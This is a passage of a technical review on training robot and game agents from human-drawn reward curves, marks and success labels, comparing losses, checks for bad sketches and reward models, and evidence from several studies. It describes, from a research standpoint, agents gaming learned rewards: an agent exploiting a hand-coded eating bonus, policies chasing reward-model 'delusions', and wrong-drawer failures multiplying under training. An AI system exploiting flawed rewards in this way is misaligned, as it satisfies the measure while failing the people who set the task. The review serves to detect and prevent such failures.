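−ln σ(U(earlier) − U(later)), if all marks between them are negative

C × (U(later) − U(earlier))², if there are no marks between them

where C is a weight. The model ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. In the stacking video, the four clicks would fall at frames 60, 110, 150 and 170.

| Earlier frame | Later frame | Marks between them | What the pair teaches |
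|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | First grip | Frame 100 is better |
| 70 | 100 | None | The frames are equally good |
| 100 | 130 | Slip | Frame 130 is worse |
| 160 | 190 | Finished stack | Frame 190 is better |
| 100 | 190 | Slip, second grip, finished stack | Nothing |

No pair in this video compares the first grip with the finished stack, because the slip always lies between them. The model has to infer that the stack is better from the second grip's similarity to the first. A sketch would show this directly, since the first grip has a height of 0.6 and the finished stack has a height of 0.9.

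The loss assumes that annotators mark everything that matters. If someone overlooks the slip, the third line of the formula trains the model to treat a held block and a dropped block as equally good. All marks carry the same weight, so entering the right room can count for as much as finishing the task. The team warned that this may produce short-sighted agents. For example, if annotators mark each block removal as a setback, an agent that has to take apart a badly built tower before building a better one would lose reward for every block it removes.

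The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(next) − U(now), so an agent that holds the duck and waits earns nothing. Success raises the utility instead of returning it to 0, so the agent needs no separate bonus for finishing.

To train the model to use the instruction, the team created artificial mistakes. In about a third of the training episodes, it replaced the instruction or one of the player's answers with one from another recording, so that the behaviour no longer fitted. The team also trained the model to imitate human players, which improved its predictions.

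The agent started from a policy that imitated people, then trained on the learned reward while continuing to imitate. In live sessions, people judged 89 per cent of its interactions successful, about 93 per cent of the rate for human players in the same role. On a test in which it had to put one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent that only imitated. The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving objects. For building towers, the team repeated the cycle with about 55,000 new episodes and then another 66,000, and after the second round the agent scored higher than human players. These strong results took 5.1 million marks, so they are little guide to what a project with a few hundred recordings could achieve.

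### Is comparing better than fitting?

Cabi and colleagues gave a good reason for ranking but reported no agent trained with regression on the same sketches, so their success doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. The closest test used marks instead of sketches. The Interactive Agents Team also trained a model to predict whether each step had a positive click, a negative click or none, and used the predictions as rewards. Agents trained this way did better than the imitating agent but significantly worse than those trained with comparisons. This is a fairer test than most because both models learned from the same kind of annotation, although one rewarded agents with occasional clicks and the other with a gradual change in utility.

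Results from other fields are mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which studies when comparisons help in learning from numerical labels, cites work in which comparisons did better for mathematical reasoning and for ranking the quality of recorded speech. It also cites Christiano and colleagues' work on Atari games, where neither approach was consistently better. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two approaches on language-model answers for which people had given both scores and preferences, and regression did much better. The preference data left out pairs that people could not tell apart, which left less data for learning from comparisons. Scores for written answers may also be more consistent than the heights of curves.

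*Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses comparisons for robot rewards, even though its training rewards are exact and no annotator is involved, for two reasons. Comparisons let a single model learn from tasks with different scales, from plain success labels, or from the order of frames in a demonstration. The scale of the rewards also carries little meaning, because multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

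That second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that only has to get the order right can also stretch one part of the scale and squash another, which can change the best policy. Suppose one model scores a dropped, held and stacked block 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and another keeps the same order but scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. If an arm drops the block in one of every five attempts to stack it, an attempt has an expected score of 0.76 under both models, so the arm should try to stack the block under the first model and keep holding it under the second.

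Adding a constant can also cause problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If every predicted reward rises by 1, all the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula stay the same. But in a treasure hunt where the agent loses 1 point per step until it finds the treasure, an extra point per step would cancel the penalty for taking too long. A team that uses comparisons in such a game has to set the reward level some other way, for instance by shifting the rewards so that they average 0. Regression sets the level by itself, provided the heights of the annotators' curves can be trusted.

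### What a single frame cannot show

A reward model that receives one frame at a time must give the same reward to frames that look the same, whichever loss a team chooses. If a single curve tracked progress on all three apples, regression could therefore only predict an average height for a bare wall. With ranking, if the sketch is more than 0.2 higher for a wall seen after an apple than for the same wall seen before it, the pair's loss is r − r + 0.1 = 0.1 for any predicted reward r, so training cannot reduce it.

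Rahtz and colleagues concluded that teams should consider carefully, at the start of a project, whether such a model will be enough. Their own model could detect that an apple was close but not that the agent had just eaten one, so they needed the bonus rule that the agent exploited.

The stacking video has similar gaps. Frames 100 and 160 both show the gripper holding the green block, so they should get about the same reward, even though the arm dropped the block once in between. The model can penalise the drop while the block is falling or lying on its side, but not afterwards. If the task required the arm to wipe the block before stacking it, the model also couldn't detect whether it had.

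More input solves some of these problems.

| Input to the reward model | Used by | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | Cabi and colleagues, Rahtz and colleagues | Where things are | Movement and past events |
| Three images and the actions | Ji and Chen | Direction of movement | Anything before the clip |
| Five frames | Rahtz and colleagues, for sparse labels | An apple disappearing | How many apples the agent ate earlier |
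| The whole episode so far | Interactive Agents Team | Earlier events, such as an instruction or a mistake | Anything the recording missed |

A few extra frames add little history. In the apple game, which runs at 60 steps a second, five frames cover less than a tenth of a second. For the DeepMind robot, at ten frames a second, they cover half a second, which is long enough to show a block slipping but too short to still include the slip when the arm grips the block again.

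The Interactive Agents Team gave its reward model an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. This memory lets the model count apples, but also frames, which makes it easier for the model to learn to reward the passing of time. Including failed episodes in the training data, where time passes but the curve stays low, makes this less likely. The arena in the apple game also contains two columns that show how much time is left, so the model can infer the time from any single frame in which they are visible.

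Memory also changes how a team has to collect sketches. If the agent in the apple game ate an apple before a 50-frame clip began, the contractor can't tell from the clip, and a model trained on it lacks that information too. The team would have to show whole episodes, or display the number of apples eaten so far beside the video and give the same number to the model.

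## How are bad curves and faulty reward models found?

Training produces a reward model even when the sketches are bad, so Rahtz and colleagues checked the sketches before training and the reward model afterwards. They still found some faults only when the agent was running.

### Looking through the sketches

The quickest check is to plot the sketches in a grid so that one person can scan many at once. In a grid of stacking sketches, for example, a flat line would stand out among the rising curves.

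Rahtz and colleagues also counted the sketches that stayed close to 0 throughout, those that went above or below 0, and those that passed 0.7 or −0.7 on the rescaled range from −1 to 1. They made the same counts for individual frames. They plotted how the sketches varied in their highest and lowest values, range, total and number of distinct values.

An odd result can mean a careless contractor or an unusual clip:

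| What the statistics show | Possible fault | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All values close to 0 | The contractor drew nothing | The agent faced a wall throughout |
| Only one or two distinct values | The contractor stopped paying attention | The agent stood still |
| Values between −1 and 0 | The contractor broke the rule against them | The line passed through them on its way down |
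| No values above 0.7 in a whole batch | The contractor avoids the top of the scale | No clip shows an apple close by |

Someone therefore has to watch the clip before rejecting the sketch. The team ran similar checks on recordings of contractors playing the game, some of whom had stood idle or walked in a straight line. In these recordings, it counted the steps without any action, the changes of action and the different actions used.

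### Sorting sketches by loss

A sketch can look normal but not match its video. To find such mistakes, Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model on the sketches and sorted them by training loss, the remaining error between the predicted and drawn heights. The sketches with the highest loss tended to have serious problems. The team corrected them, retrained the model and sorted again, until they found nothing more to correct. A small network suits this task because a large one could memorise the mistakes, which would then have a low loss.

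A high loss shows that a sketch is unusual, not necessarily that it is wrong. Suppose 20 stacking sketches include frames in which the grip looks similar. Eighteen annotators draw 0.6 for these frames. One draws 0.1 after confusing the two blocks, and another draws 0.3 after noticing that the gripper holds the block by its edge. If the model cannot tell the frames apart, it predicts the average, 0.56. If the team then changes the 0.1 to 0.6, the average rises to 0.585.

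| Sketch | Height | Squared error before the correction | Squared error after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |
| Confused the blocks | 0.1, corrected to 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.0002 |
| Noticed the edge grip | 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.081 |

The careful sketch is now at the top of the list. If the team "corrects" it too, the loss drops to zero, and the model loses its only warning about edge grips.

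Correct sketches of rare events can also have a high loss, because the model has few examples to learn from. Sketches with sudden drops can too. If a contractor draws a fall from 0.75 to −1 one frame later than the model predicts it, the squared error for that frame is 1.75² ≈ 3.1. Averaged over a 50-frame clip, this gives about the same loss as being wrong by 0.25 on every frame. Mistakes that most annotators share have a low loss, because the model learns to make them too.

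Rahtz and colleagues do not report how many sketches they corrected or whether the corrections improved the agent. Having a second person sketch the worst-ranked clips without seeing the first curve would be safer. If both people draw 0.3, the low value is probably worth keeping. The team could also limit corrections to clear breaches of the written rules, such as a curve above zero when no apple is in view.

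### Why a low test loss is not enough

After training, a team can test the reward model on sketches it has held back, which have to include rare situations. Only about 10 of the first 500 apple clips showed the agent eating, so a test set made of a random tenth of the clips would include none of them about one time in three. Rahtz and colleagues therefore divided the frames into the three groups they had used to balance training (close to an apple, close to a hazard, and neither) and split each group into training and test sets.

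As described, this method splits individual frames between the two sets, so nearly identical frames from one clip can end up in both and inflate the score. Splitting by whole clips, with examples of every situation in both sets, would avoid this.

The test loss was a relatively poor guide to the agent's performance. Rahtz and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the clips came from random actions or a search for extreme rewards, so they did not necessarily show what the agent would encounter. Second, the agent's bonus for eating depended on exact heights, which varied from sketch to sketch.

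Another reason is that the test loss is an average over frames, while the agent seeks out the frames with the highest predicted reward. Suppose model A overestimates the reward for every frame by 0.1. Model B is exact, except that it predicts 0.9 instead of 0 for the 1 per cent of frames that show one kind of wall.

test loss of A = 0.1² = 0.01

test loss of B = 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081

Model B has the lower loss, but an agent that uses it may spend the whole episode facing the wall. Model A's error is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every plan.

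Rahtz and colleagues tried to build a better test set. They steered simple routes through the learned simulator, starting far from an apple and walking straight towards it, then carefully sketched the clips themselves. They gave up because doing this for all six versions of the arena would have taken too long, though they thought it was probably the most principled solution. The clips would have tested whether the reward model predicted the right heights on an ordinary approach, but not in odd situations like the wall, where a high reward is most likely to be wrong.

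In the end, the team chose the reward model's settings by how well the resulting agents performed in the real game. The researchers acknowledge that this would not work for a real-world task, where testing a faulty reward model could cause the accidents the method is meant to prevent. Their count of unsafe behaviour during training covers only the contractors' mistakes and so leaves out any falls in these trial runs. The trials are also slow. An episode of 900 steps took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, so 100 full-length episodes would take 25 hours.

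### Steering through the simulator

The most informative check was interactive probing. A person steers through the learned simulator with the keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues used this to see how consistently the reward model responded to apples, and whether it responded to the third apple while the gate was still closed.

The same tool helps explain failures. If the agent stops just short of an apple, a person can restart the simulator from that point and walk the last few steps. The team could also look at the plans the agent imagined but rejected. In one episode, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. One of its rejected plans led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

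| What the person finds | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| The scene breaks up on the way to the apple | Simulator |
| The apple stays clear, but the predicted reward does not rise | Reward model |
| The images and rewards are right, but no plan leads to the apple | Planning method |
| Turning away from the apple earns the bonus | Bonus rule |

The more common faults in the reward model were predictions that fluctuated, failed to rise steadily as the agent approached an apple, or were just far enough off for the agent to miss the bonus. The model rarely failed to respond to an apple in plain view.

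Probing takes a person's time for every model, so it was unsuitable for comparing many settings. A team could instead save the probing clips and run every candidate model on the same frames. Nobody would need to sketch reward curves for the clips, because the team would only check whether the predicted reward rises as the agent approaches an apple. Without a simulator, a person could move the blocks by hand in front of the robot's cameras, though the hand in the picture might distort the predictions.

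### Testing the direction of the reward

Recent audits of robot reward models also test order and direction instead of exact heights. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. These are mostly large pretrained models, not networks trained on one task's sketches, but the same tests would work for both. They include four sets of difficult cases, which would look like this for block stacking:

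| What the test separates | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| A movement from its effect | The arm goes through the motions with an empty gripper | A lower score than for a real stack |
| A finished action from the right one | The arm stacks the blue block instead of the green one | A lower score than for the green block |
| A lasting success from a lost one | The finished stack falls over | The reward drops |
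| What happened from what the camera shows | The arm hides both blocks | "Cannot tell" |

None of the 27 models handled all four, and none had a way to report that the view was insufficient.

*RoboReward* (2026), which tests models that grade robot videos from 1 to 5, has an example of the first problem. The task was to pull out a drawer, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to a video in which the drawer stayed closed and a 2 to one in which the robot opened it. Comparing the two videos reveals the error without anyone having to decide the exact scores.

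Liang and colleagues also show that a common test, which measures how closely predicted progress correlates with time in successful recordings, can mislead. A control that used only the elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000, better than every model. The reward model RoboReward-4B scored 0.807 but detected only 4.4 per cent of the moments when progress was lost. Plain accuracy can mislead too, because about nine in ten changes in the recordings were gains. Answering "rising" every time would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and no model reached 87 per cent. A team can check its own tests by scoring a control that uses only elapsed time. If the control does well, the test cannot distinguish progress from the passing of time.

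A team can also check a reward model without curves, by comparing it with people's rankings of whole episodes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, added up the rewards that three models predicted for each recording and compared the resulting order with human evaluators' scores. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs of recordings for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 per cent. All three models gave rising rewards to a robot that knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid. Longer recordings add up more rewards, so a team should compare recordings of similar length.

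Results also need to be split by type of failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if robots had succeeded at their tasks. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where chance is 0.50. But no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts.

### Predicting which failures will grow

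An average can hide the failure that training will make more common. For Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts. Before training, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, successes scored higher only 54 per cent of the time. Those attempts made up 17 per cent of failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure:

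0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17 to 27 per cent, but it also raised the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 25 per cent. A team that looked only at accuracy and success would have missed the increase in these failures. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures.

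The explanation is that a failure does not have to outscore success to become more common. If training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, the best policy changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to

exp(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The table applies this to the drawer figures, with an illustrative β of 0.5 and every attempt given the average score for its outcome.

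| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Any other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both grow at the expense of attempts that achieve little. This leads to a check that a team can run before training:

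1. Run the starting policy and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
3. Compare the average score for wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect them to become more common.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is between 0.61 and the overall average of 0.32. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, it covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to label. Luo and colleagues point out that training can also create new behaviour.

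### The repair cycle

Cabi and colleagues used a repair cycle to correct their reward model's errors on new behaviour. In early rounds, their policies often exploited "delusions", their term for high predicted rewards for undesired behaviour. The team had some of these episodes sketched and retrained the reward model, usually two or three times per task, until its predictions were satisfactory.

Suppose the arm pushes the green block against the side of the red one, and the reward model predicts 0.95 but the annotator draws 0.3. One part of the team's loss is then 10 × (0.95 − 0.7) = 2.5, so training lowers the prediction. But this part falls to zero at 0.7, and the ranking part lowers the prediction further only if the annotator drew another frame of the same episode clearly higher and the model does not already score that frame at least 0.1 higher. The false stack could therefore keep a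 reward of 0.7, the same as for a block held just above its target. After retraining, a team should check the new predictions for the episodes it has just sketched, and keep those episodes as a test for later rounds.

The stacking agents improved with each round, but the later ones had more recordings to learn from as well as better rewards. The three agents trained on about 82, 94 and 100 per cent of the recordings that the team eventually collected. Cabi and colleagues do not report how many delusions each round removed. Tian and colleagues provide separate evidence that examples of failure help. When they showed a general-purpose AI model videos of real robot failures before asking it to score new recordings, its judgements matched people's more often.

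In this cycle, the robot has to misbehave before anyone can correct the reward. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by generating their 200 clips in the learned simulator, with actions chosen to make the predicted reward as high or as low as possible. The simulator and the reward model are both neural networks, so a computer can search for these actions by calculating how a small change in each one would alter the predicted reward. A high-reward clip of a bare wall would show that the model rewards the wrong thing, and a low-reward clip of a nearby apple would show that it had missed the apple.

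The search used only the reward model's predictions, without the hard-coded bonus, so it was not designed to find the trick of turning away from an apple to collect that bonus. It can also exploit errors in the simulator and produce scenes that could never occur in the game. Rahtz and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on 200 more random clips, so it is unclear how much the search itself helped.

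Some faults can be repaired without more labels. After each attempt in a simulator, Luo and colleagues moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those, so a robot that had stacked the wrong cube got no credit for moving it. In one version of the stacking task, training on the original scores raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. With the new scores, that rate fell to zero and the success rate rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

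## Do the curves train better agents than simpler feedback?

No published experiment seems to have compared agents trained on curves with agents trained on simpler feedback when both groups of annotators had the same recordings and the same amount of time. Agents trained on reward sketches have learned difficult tasks, so sketches clearly work. Whether success labels or a few marks would have worked as well is hard to tell, because experiments that vary the feedback usually vary something else too.

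### Success rates on a real robot

Cabi and colleagues tested their final lifting and stacking agents under three conditions. The normal condition used rectangular green blocks that were common in the training data, with large red objects near the centre of the basket. The hard condition used more varied objects and put smaller red ones in more varied places. In the unseen condition, the green objects had never appeared in training. For each condition, an operator set up ten starting positions and judged whether each attempt succeeded.

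The team also trained agents with parts of the method removed. The table gives success rates in per cent for the normal, hard and unseen conditions, and the total over all 60 attempts.

| Training | Lifting | Stacking | Successes in 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80, 80, 50 | 60, 40, 40 | 35 |
| Without the recordings of random movements | 80, 70, 20 | 50, 30, 30 | 28 |
| Only recordings of the task itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 1 |
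| Simpler learning algorithm | 30, 20, 10 | 20, 0, 0 | 8 |

With ten attempts per condition, a measured rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 49 and 94 per cent. The difference between 35 and 28 successes could also be due to chance. The result for lifting a cloth is more reliable, because the team tested the agent 50 times from random starting positions. It succeeded in 74 per cent of those attempts, which puts the true rate between about 60 and 84 per cent.

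None of these changes affected the feedback, yet the number of successes ranged from 1 to 35. The simpler algorithm, for instance, predicted only the average return of an action instead of the full range of possible returns. Because the results depend so much on the recordings and the algorithm, we can't judge the value of sketches by comparing this robot with someone else's. Cabi and colleagues cite an earlier system that lifted blocks in 64 per cent of attempts and stacked them in 35 per cent, but note that the physical set-ups differed.

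The USB agent's success rate of over 80 per cent within eight hours is an average over three training runs, each with about 65 sketches beyond the demonstrations. Success labels would have been easy to give in this task, since the plug is either in the port or not. But the team did not train an agent on success labels, or on any feedback other than sketches, in its experiments. The results therefore show that sketches are enough for these tasks, but not whether simpler feedback would also have been enough.

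### Sketches against three labels

Rahtz and colleagues did make such a comparison. They ran their whole method a second time with sparse labels instead of sketches. Contractors labelled a moment "good" when the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" when it was near a hazard, and "neutral" otherwise. These are the results in the arena with the open edge:

| Agent | Apples eaten per episode, out of 3 |
|---|---|
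| Trained on sketches | 2 |
| Trained on sparse labels | Barely 1 |
| Random movements | 1, with a fall in about half the episodes |
| Conventional reinforcement learning, with the game's true score | 3, after more than 900 falls in training |

The sketch result is the median of 15 runs of 100 episodes each. The runs used three reward models, all trained on the same sketches, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different contractor.

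The agent trained on sparse labels ate about as many apples as one that moved at random, because only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed the reward model an apple being eaten. By contrast, a sketch gave the reward model information whenever an apple was in view.

This makes the comparison less informative than it looks, because the two kinds of feedback differed in what they described as well as in how finely they described it. The sketches rated how close the agent was to an apple, and the labels recorded whether it ate one. Contractors could have used a label for "close to an apple", which would have applied to many more frames. There were three other differences:

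- The agent trained on sketches received the programmed bonus for eating. The baselines did not.
- The reward model for sparse labels received five frames at a time instead of one.
- The search for informative clips in the second round probably worked less well with sparse labels. With sketches, a small step towards an apple raises the predicted reward slightly. With labels for eating, nothing changes until the agent reaches the apple. Rahtz and colleagues suspected this problem but could not test for it, because their sparse reward models were so poor.

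The shortage of examples was also partly avoidable. The contractors who recorded 15,000 episodes for the learned simulator had instructions to eat apples some of the time. Labelling some of those episodes would have given the reward model more examples of success than random clips did.

A fairer test could use the existing sketches, without any new annotation. A team could replace every height of 0.7 or more with 1, every hazard with −1 and everything else with 0, then train a reward model on these values and keep the bonus. If the agent still ate two apples, the exact heights would have added little. If it ate fewer, that would probably be because it no longer earned anything for turning towards a distant apple.

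Rahtz and colleagues also trained reward models on different shares of their 700 sketches, and the agent's performance stopped improving at about 250. At the contractors' average pace, 250 sketches take about three and a half hours. Beyond that point, something else probably limited the agent, such as the blurry simulator. Drawing fewer sketches would have saved little time, because recording the play for the simulator took 160 person-hours and all the sketching took 10.

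### When is a success label enough?

Konyushkova and colleagues compared success labels with per-frame labels on a simulated Jaco robot arm. Its tasks were to put an object in a box, insert an object, slide an object and stack a banana. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes for each task and used half to train reward models. For some models, the only human input was a list of successful demonstrations. Others received a reward for every frame, but for far fewer demonstrations.

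| Task | Demonstrations with a success label | Demonstrations with per-frame labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an object in a box | 181 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Inserting an object | 199 | 16 | 12.4 |
| Sliding an object | 206 | 19 | 10.8 |
| Stacking a banana | 371 | 47 | 7.9 |

Agents trained with the best method for each kind of label performed almost as well as agents trained on the simulator's true reward. Agents that just copied the demonstrations reached a third to two thirds of that level. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that per-frame labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations, but that detailed labels could help when there are only 20 to 50.

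With success labels, their method has to work out when each success happened:

1. Choose one time, such as frame 150, and treat every later frame of each demonstration as a success. Treat all other frames, including those of the unlabelled recordings, as failures.
2. Split the recordings into two halves and train a reward model on each.
3. Have each model predict new labels for the half it was not trained on.
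4. Train new models on these predictions and repeat.

Suppose that in one demonstration the arm does not finish the task until frame 170, and the first step wrongly treats 20 frames of unfinished work as success. These frames were not in the training data of the model trained on the other half, so it cannot have memorised the mistake. That data did include many similar frames that the first step treated as failures, so the model will probably give these 20 a lower value.

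The unlabelled recordings mattered more than the kind of label. Reward models trained only on the demonstrations with per-frame labels sometimes produced agents no better than those that copied demonstrations. Adding the unlabelled recordings, with a reward of 0 for every frame, brought the agents close to the performance of those trained on the true reward, and the smallest set of labels then worked as well as the largest. Using eight times as many per-frame labels without the recordings seldom achieved the same result.

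These results are weak evidence about drawn curves. The simulator, rather than a person, labelled the frames, giving a reward of 1 when the task was complete and 0 otherwise. Each episode ended 20 steps after success, so a successful recording had a long run of zeros followed by a short run of ones. A single mark at the moment of success would therefore have given nearly the same labels. The experiment shows how much it helps to know when success began, but it doesn't test whether grading the progress towards success helps too. The labels also had no errors of timing or judgement, which favours per-frame labels because people make more of those errors when they rate every frame.

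The claim about small numbers of demonstrations is weaker than the claim about large ones, because the experiments vary the amount of feedback for per-frame labels but not for success labels. They therefore don't show how much performance would drop with success labels on only 20 to 50 demonstrations.

### Useful policies from imperfect rewards

Better reward models do not always train better agents. Konyushkova and colleagues scored each reward model by how well it picked out successful frames, using measures that included precision, the share of frames classified as successes that actually were. Models with very high scores reliably trained good policies. Among the others, scores only roughly predicted policy quality, and on the insertion task some models with low scores still trained useful policies.

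The learning algorithm helps to explain this. The team used critic-regularised regression (CRR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that lead to higher predicted returns. For a recorded action a in situation s, it minimises

loss = −w × ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and w is the weight. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common actions in some situation, closing the gripper on the block and pushing the block away. With correct rewards, the weights might be 3 and 1, and the policy would learn to close the gripper 75 per cent of the time. If errors in the reward model reduce the first weight to 1.5, it still does so 60 per cent of the time. An action that appears in none of the recordings gets no weight, however much the reward model might overrate its result.

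D4PG, another algorithm, searches for the action with the highest predicted value even if the recordings don't contain it, so an error in the predicted values can lead it to untried actions. D4PG reached reasonable scores in two of the four tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one. CRR's results with a learned reward stayed close to its results with the true reward.

However, Cabi and colleagues successfully trained a real robot using an algorithm similar to D4PG and rewards learned from sketches. They used different recordings and corrected their reward model over several rounds, so it is unclear whether the sketches explain their success. The result of comparing feedback types could depend on the algorithm. With one that tolerates reward errors as well as CRR does, quick, rough feedback may work as well as carefully drawn curves.

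### What live ratings added

In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues had 50 people rate agents for ten minutes per game, then used a model of each person's ratings in their place for another ten. In Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen turned the same ratings into comparisons and trained the agents for longer after the person stopped, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the two maze games.

| Game | GUIDE against the game's reward alone | Comparisons from one person against GUIDE | Comparisons combined by a vote |
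|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Slightly better | Better with the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests | Better than GUIDE |
| Treasure hunt | Up to 30 per cent higher success across the two mazes | Better with the 15 top scorers, slightly worse with all 50 people | Better than GUIDE and an expert's hand-written reward |
| Hide-and-seek | Up to 30 per cent higher success across the two mazes | Better with the 15 top scorers | Better than GUIDE and an expert's hand-written reward |

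Both studies present these results as graphs, without a table of final scores. It is also unclear whether "30 per cent" is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the agent without human help succeeded in half its attempts, the figure could mean a success rate of 65 or 80 per cent.

Much of the benefit in the treasure hunt may have come from encouraging the agent to explore. After two minutes of feedback, the agents with human ratings were uncovering the maze faster than those without, but by the end of training the two groups explored at similar rates. The hand-written reward also encouraged the agent to explore while its target was out of sight, then to get closer once the target was visible. Zhang and colleagues treated this reward as an upper limit on GUIDE's performance, and the agents trained by the 15 top scorers came closer to that limit than the average agent. So the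 ratings were useful where nobody had written such a reward, but they did not beat an expert-designed one.

The comparison with the game's reward alone shows that live ratings help, but not that graded ratings help more than simple ones. GUIDE also beat the key-press system, by up to 40 percentage points in the mazes when averaged over all 50 people, but that system ignored the game's reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading either. To test that effect, a team could round every rating to −1, 0 or 1 and otherwise train the agent as before. Much of this would require no new participants, because Ji and Chen had the saved ratings and each agent's state when the person stopped. They could train the reward model on rounded ratings and continue training the agent from that state.

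Pref-GUIDE comes closer to a controlled test of what the ratings contain, because it used the same people, agents and ratings as GUIDE and changed only the reward model. Its comparisons trained better agents than the full ratings did in all three games when the raters were the 15 top scorers, even though they discard how far apart the ratings are. For live ratings at least, the exact values seem to have hurt training more than they helped. The Interactive Agents Team similarly trained better agents by comparing moments across marks than by predicting the marks. Sketches may lose more when reduced to an order, because an annotator who can scrub through the video has time to choose the heights deliberately.

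The vote among people's reward models did best overall, but it used far more feedback. In a maze game, an agent trained on one person's comparisons uses ten minutes of rating, while a vote among 50 people uses 500 minutes, so some of the vote's advantage may come from the extra data. Ji and Chen checked this by pooling people's comparisons to train a single reward model. Voting did better than pooling in both mazes, but pooling appears to have done better in bowling. Zhang and colleagues paid 20 dollars per session, and at that rate 50 people would cost at least 1,000 dollars. A team could instead spend that money on having a few people sketch recordings carefully.

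### Comparing other kinds of feedback

Broader studies of feedback leave out drawn curves. Yuan and colleagues' Uni-RLHF platform supports five kinds of feedback: comparisons of clips, comparisons of separate qualities such as speed and step size, scores for whole clips, boxes drawn around important objects, and marks on key moments. Annotators score only whole clips, as good, average or bad, because Yuan and colleagues worry that rating single moments can make an agent greedy for immediate reward, which is another form of the waiting problem in the apple game.

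Yuan and colleagues used crowdsourced feedback for 30 tasks, covering about 15 million steps, to train agents that performed about as well as agents trained with carefully hand-written rewards. This is good evidence that human feedback can replace hand-written rewards, but it does not show which kind of feedback trains better agents.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares several kinds of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, but software generated the feedback from the tasks' known rewards. Such a study can show how much an agent learns from correct answers of each kind, but not how long people take to answer or how often they make mistakes, which are the main arguments against curves. Simulated labels may also differ from human ones, as they often did in earlier work that Yuan and colleagues cite.

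When people give feedback by comparing clips, changing the interface alone can make a large difference. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing groups of clips instead of pairs. The interface shows all of an agent's recorded behaviour as a circular tree, with similar clips on the same branch. The user selects two branches, adds or removes clips if necessary, and chooses the better group. The system also suggests which groups to compare next and shows which comparisons the user has already made.

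In a simulation study, comparing groups led to returns 69 per cent higher than comparing pairs. In a separate evaluation with experts, comparing groups produced 87 per cent more preferences than comparing pairs. If the sessions were equally long, the time per preference fell by almost half.

Both figures need careful interpretation. A percentage gain in return depends on where the scale starts. If the return rises from 100 to 169, the gain is 69 per cent, but if the robot also gets 1,000 points for staying upright, the same 69-point rise is only 6 per cent. Preferences from groups are less independent than preferences from pairs. CLRVis, an older tool that Kompatscher and colleagues discuss, turns one comparison between two groups of five into 25 preferences. If the user misjudges one clip, all five preferences that involve it may be wrong.

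CLRVis applies this idea to single frames instead of clips. An annotator could rank hundreds of frames without drawing anything, for example by putting frames with a firm grip in one group and frames with an open gripper in another. This could compete with sketching, but Kompatscher and colleagues note that real users have never evaluated the tool.

### What does a useful label cost?

Time per label is a poor measure of cost when most labels teach the reward model nothing. A better one is

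cost of a useful clip = time per clip / share of clips that show something useful

In the first round of the apple game, a sketch took about 58 seconds. If half the clips had an apple in view, each useful sketch would have taken 58 / 0.5 = 116 seconds of labelling. Rahtz and colleagues do not report how long the sparse labels took. If a contractor needed only 10 seconds per clip, each clip of an apple being eaten would have taken 10 / 0.02 = 500 seconds, because only 2 per cent of the clips showed one. Under these assumptions, sketching took less time per useful clip because many more of the clips were useful.

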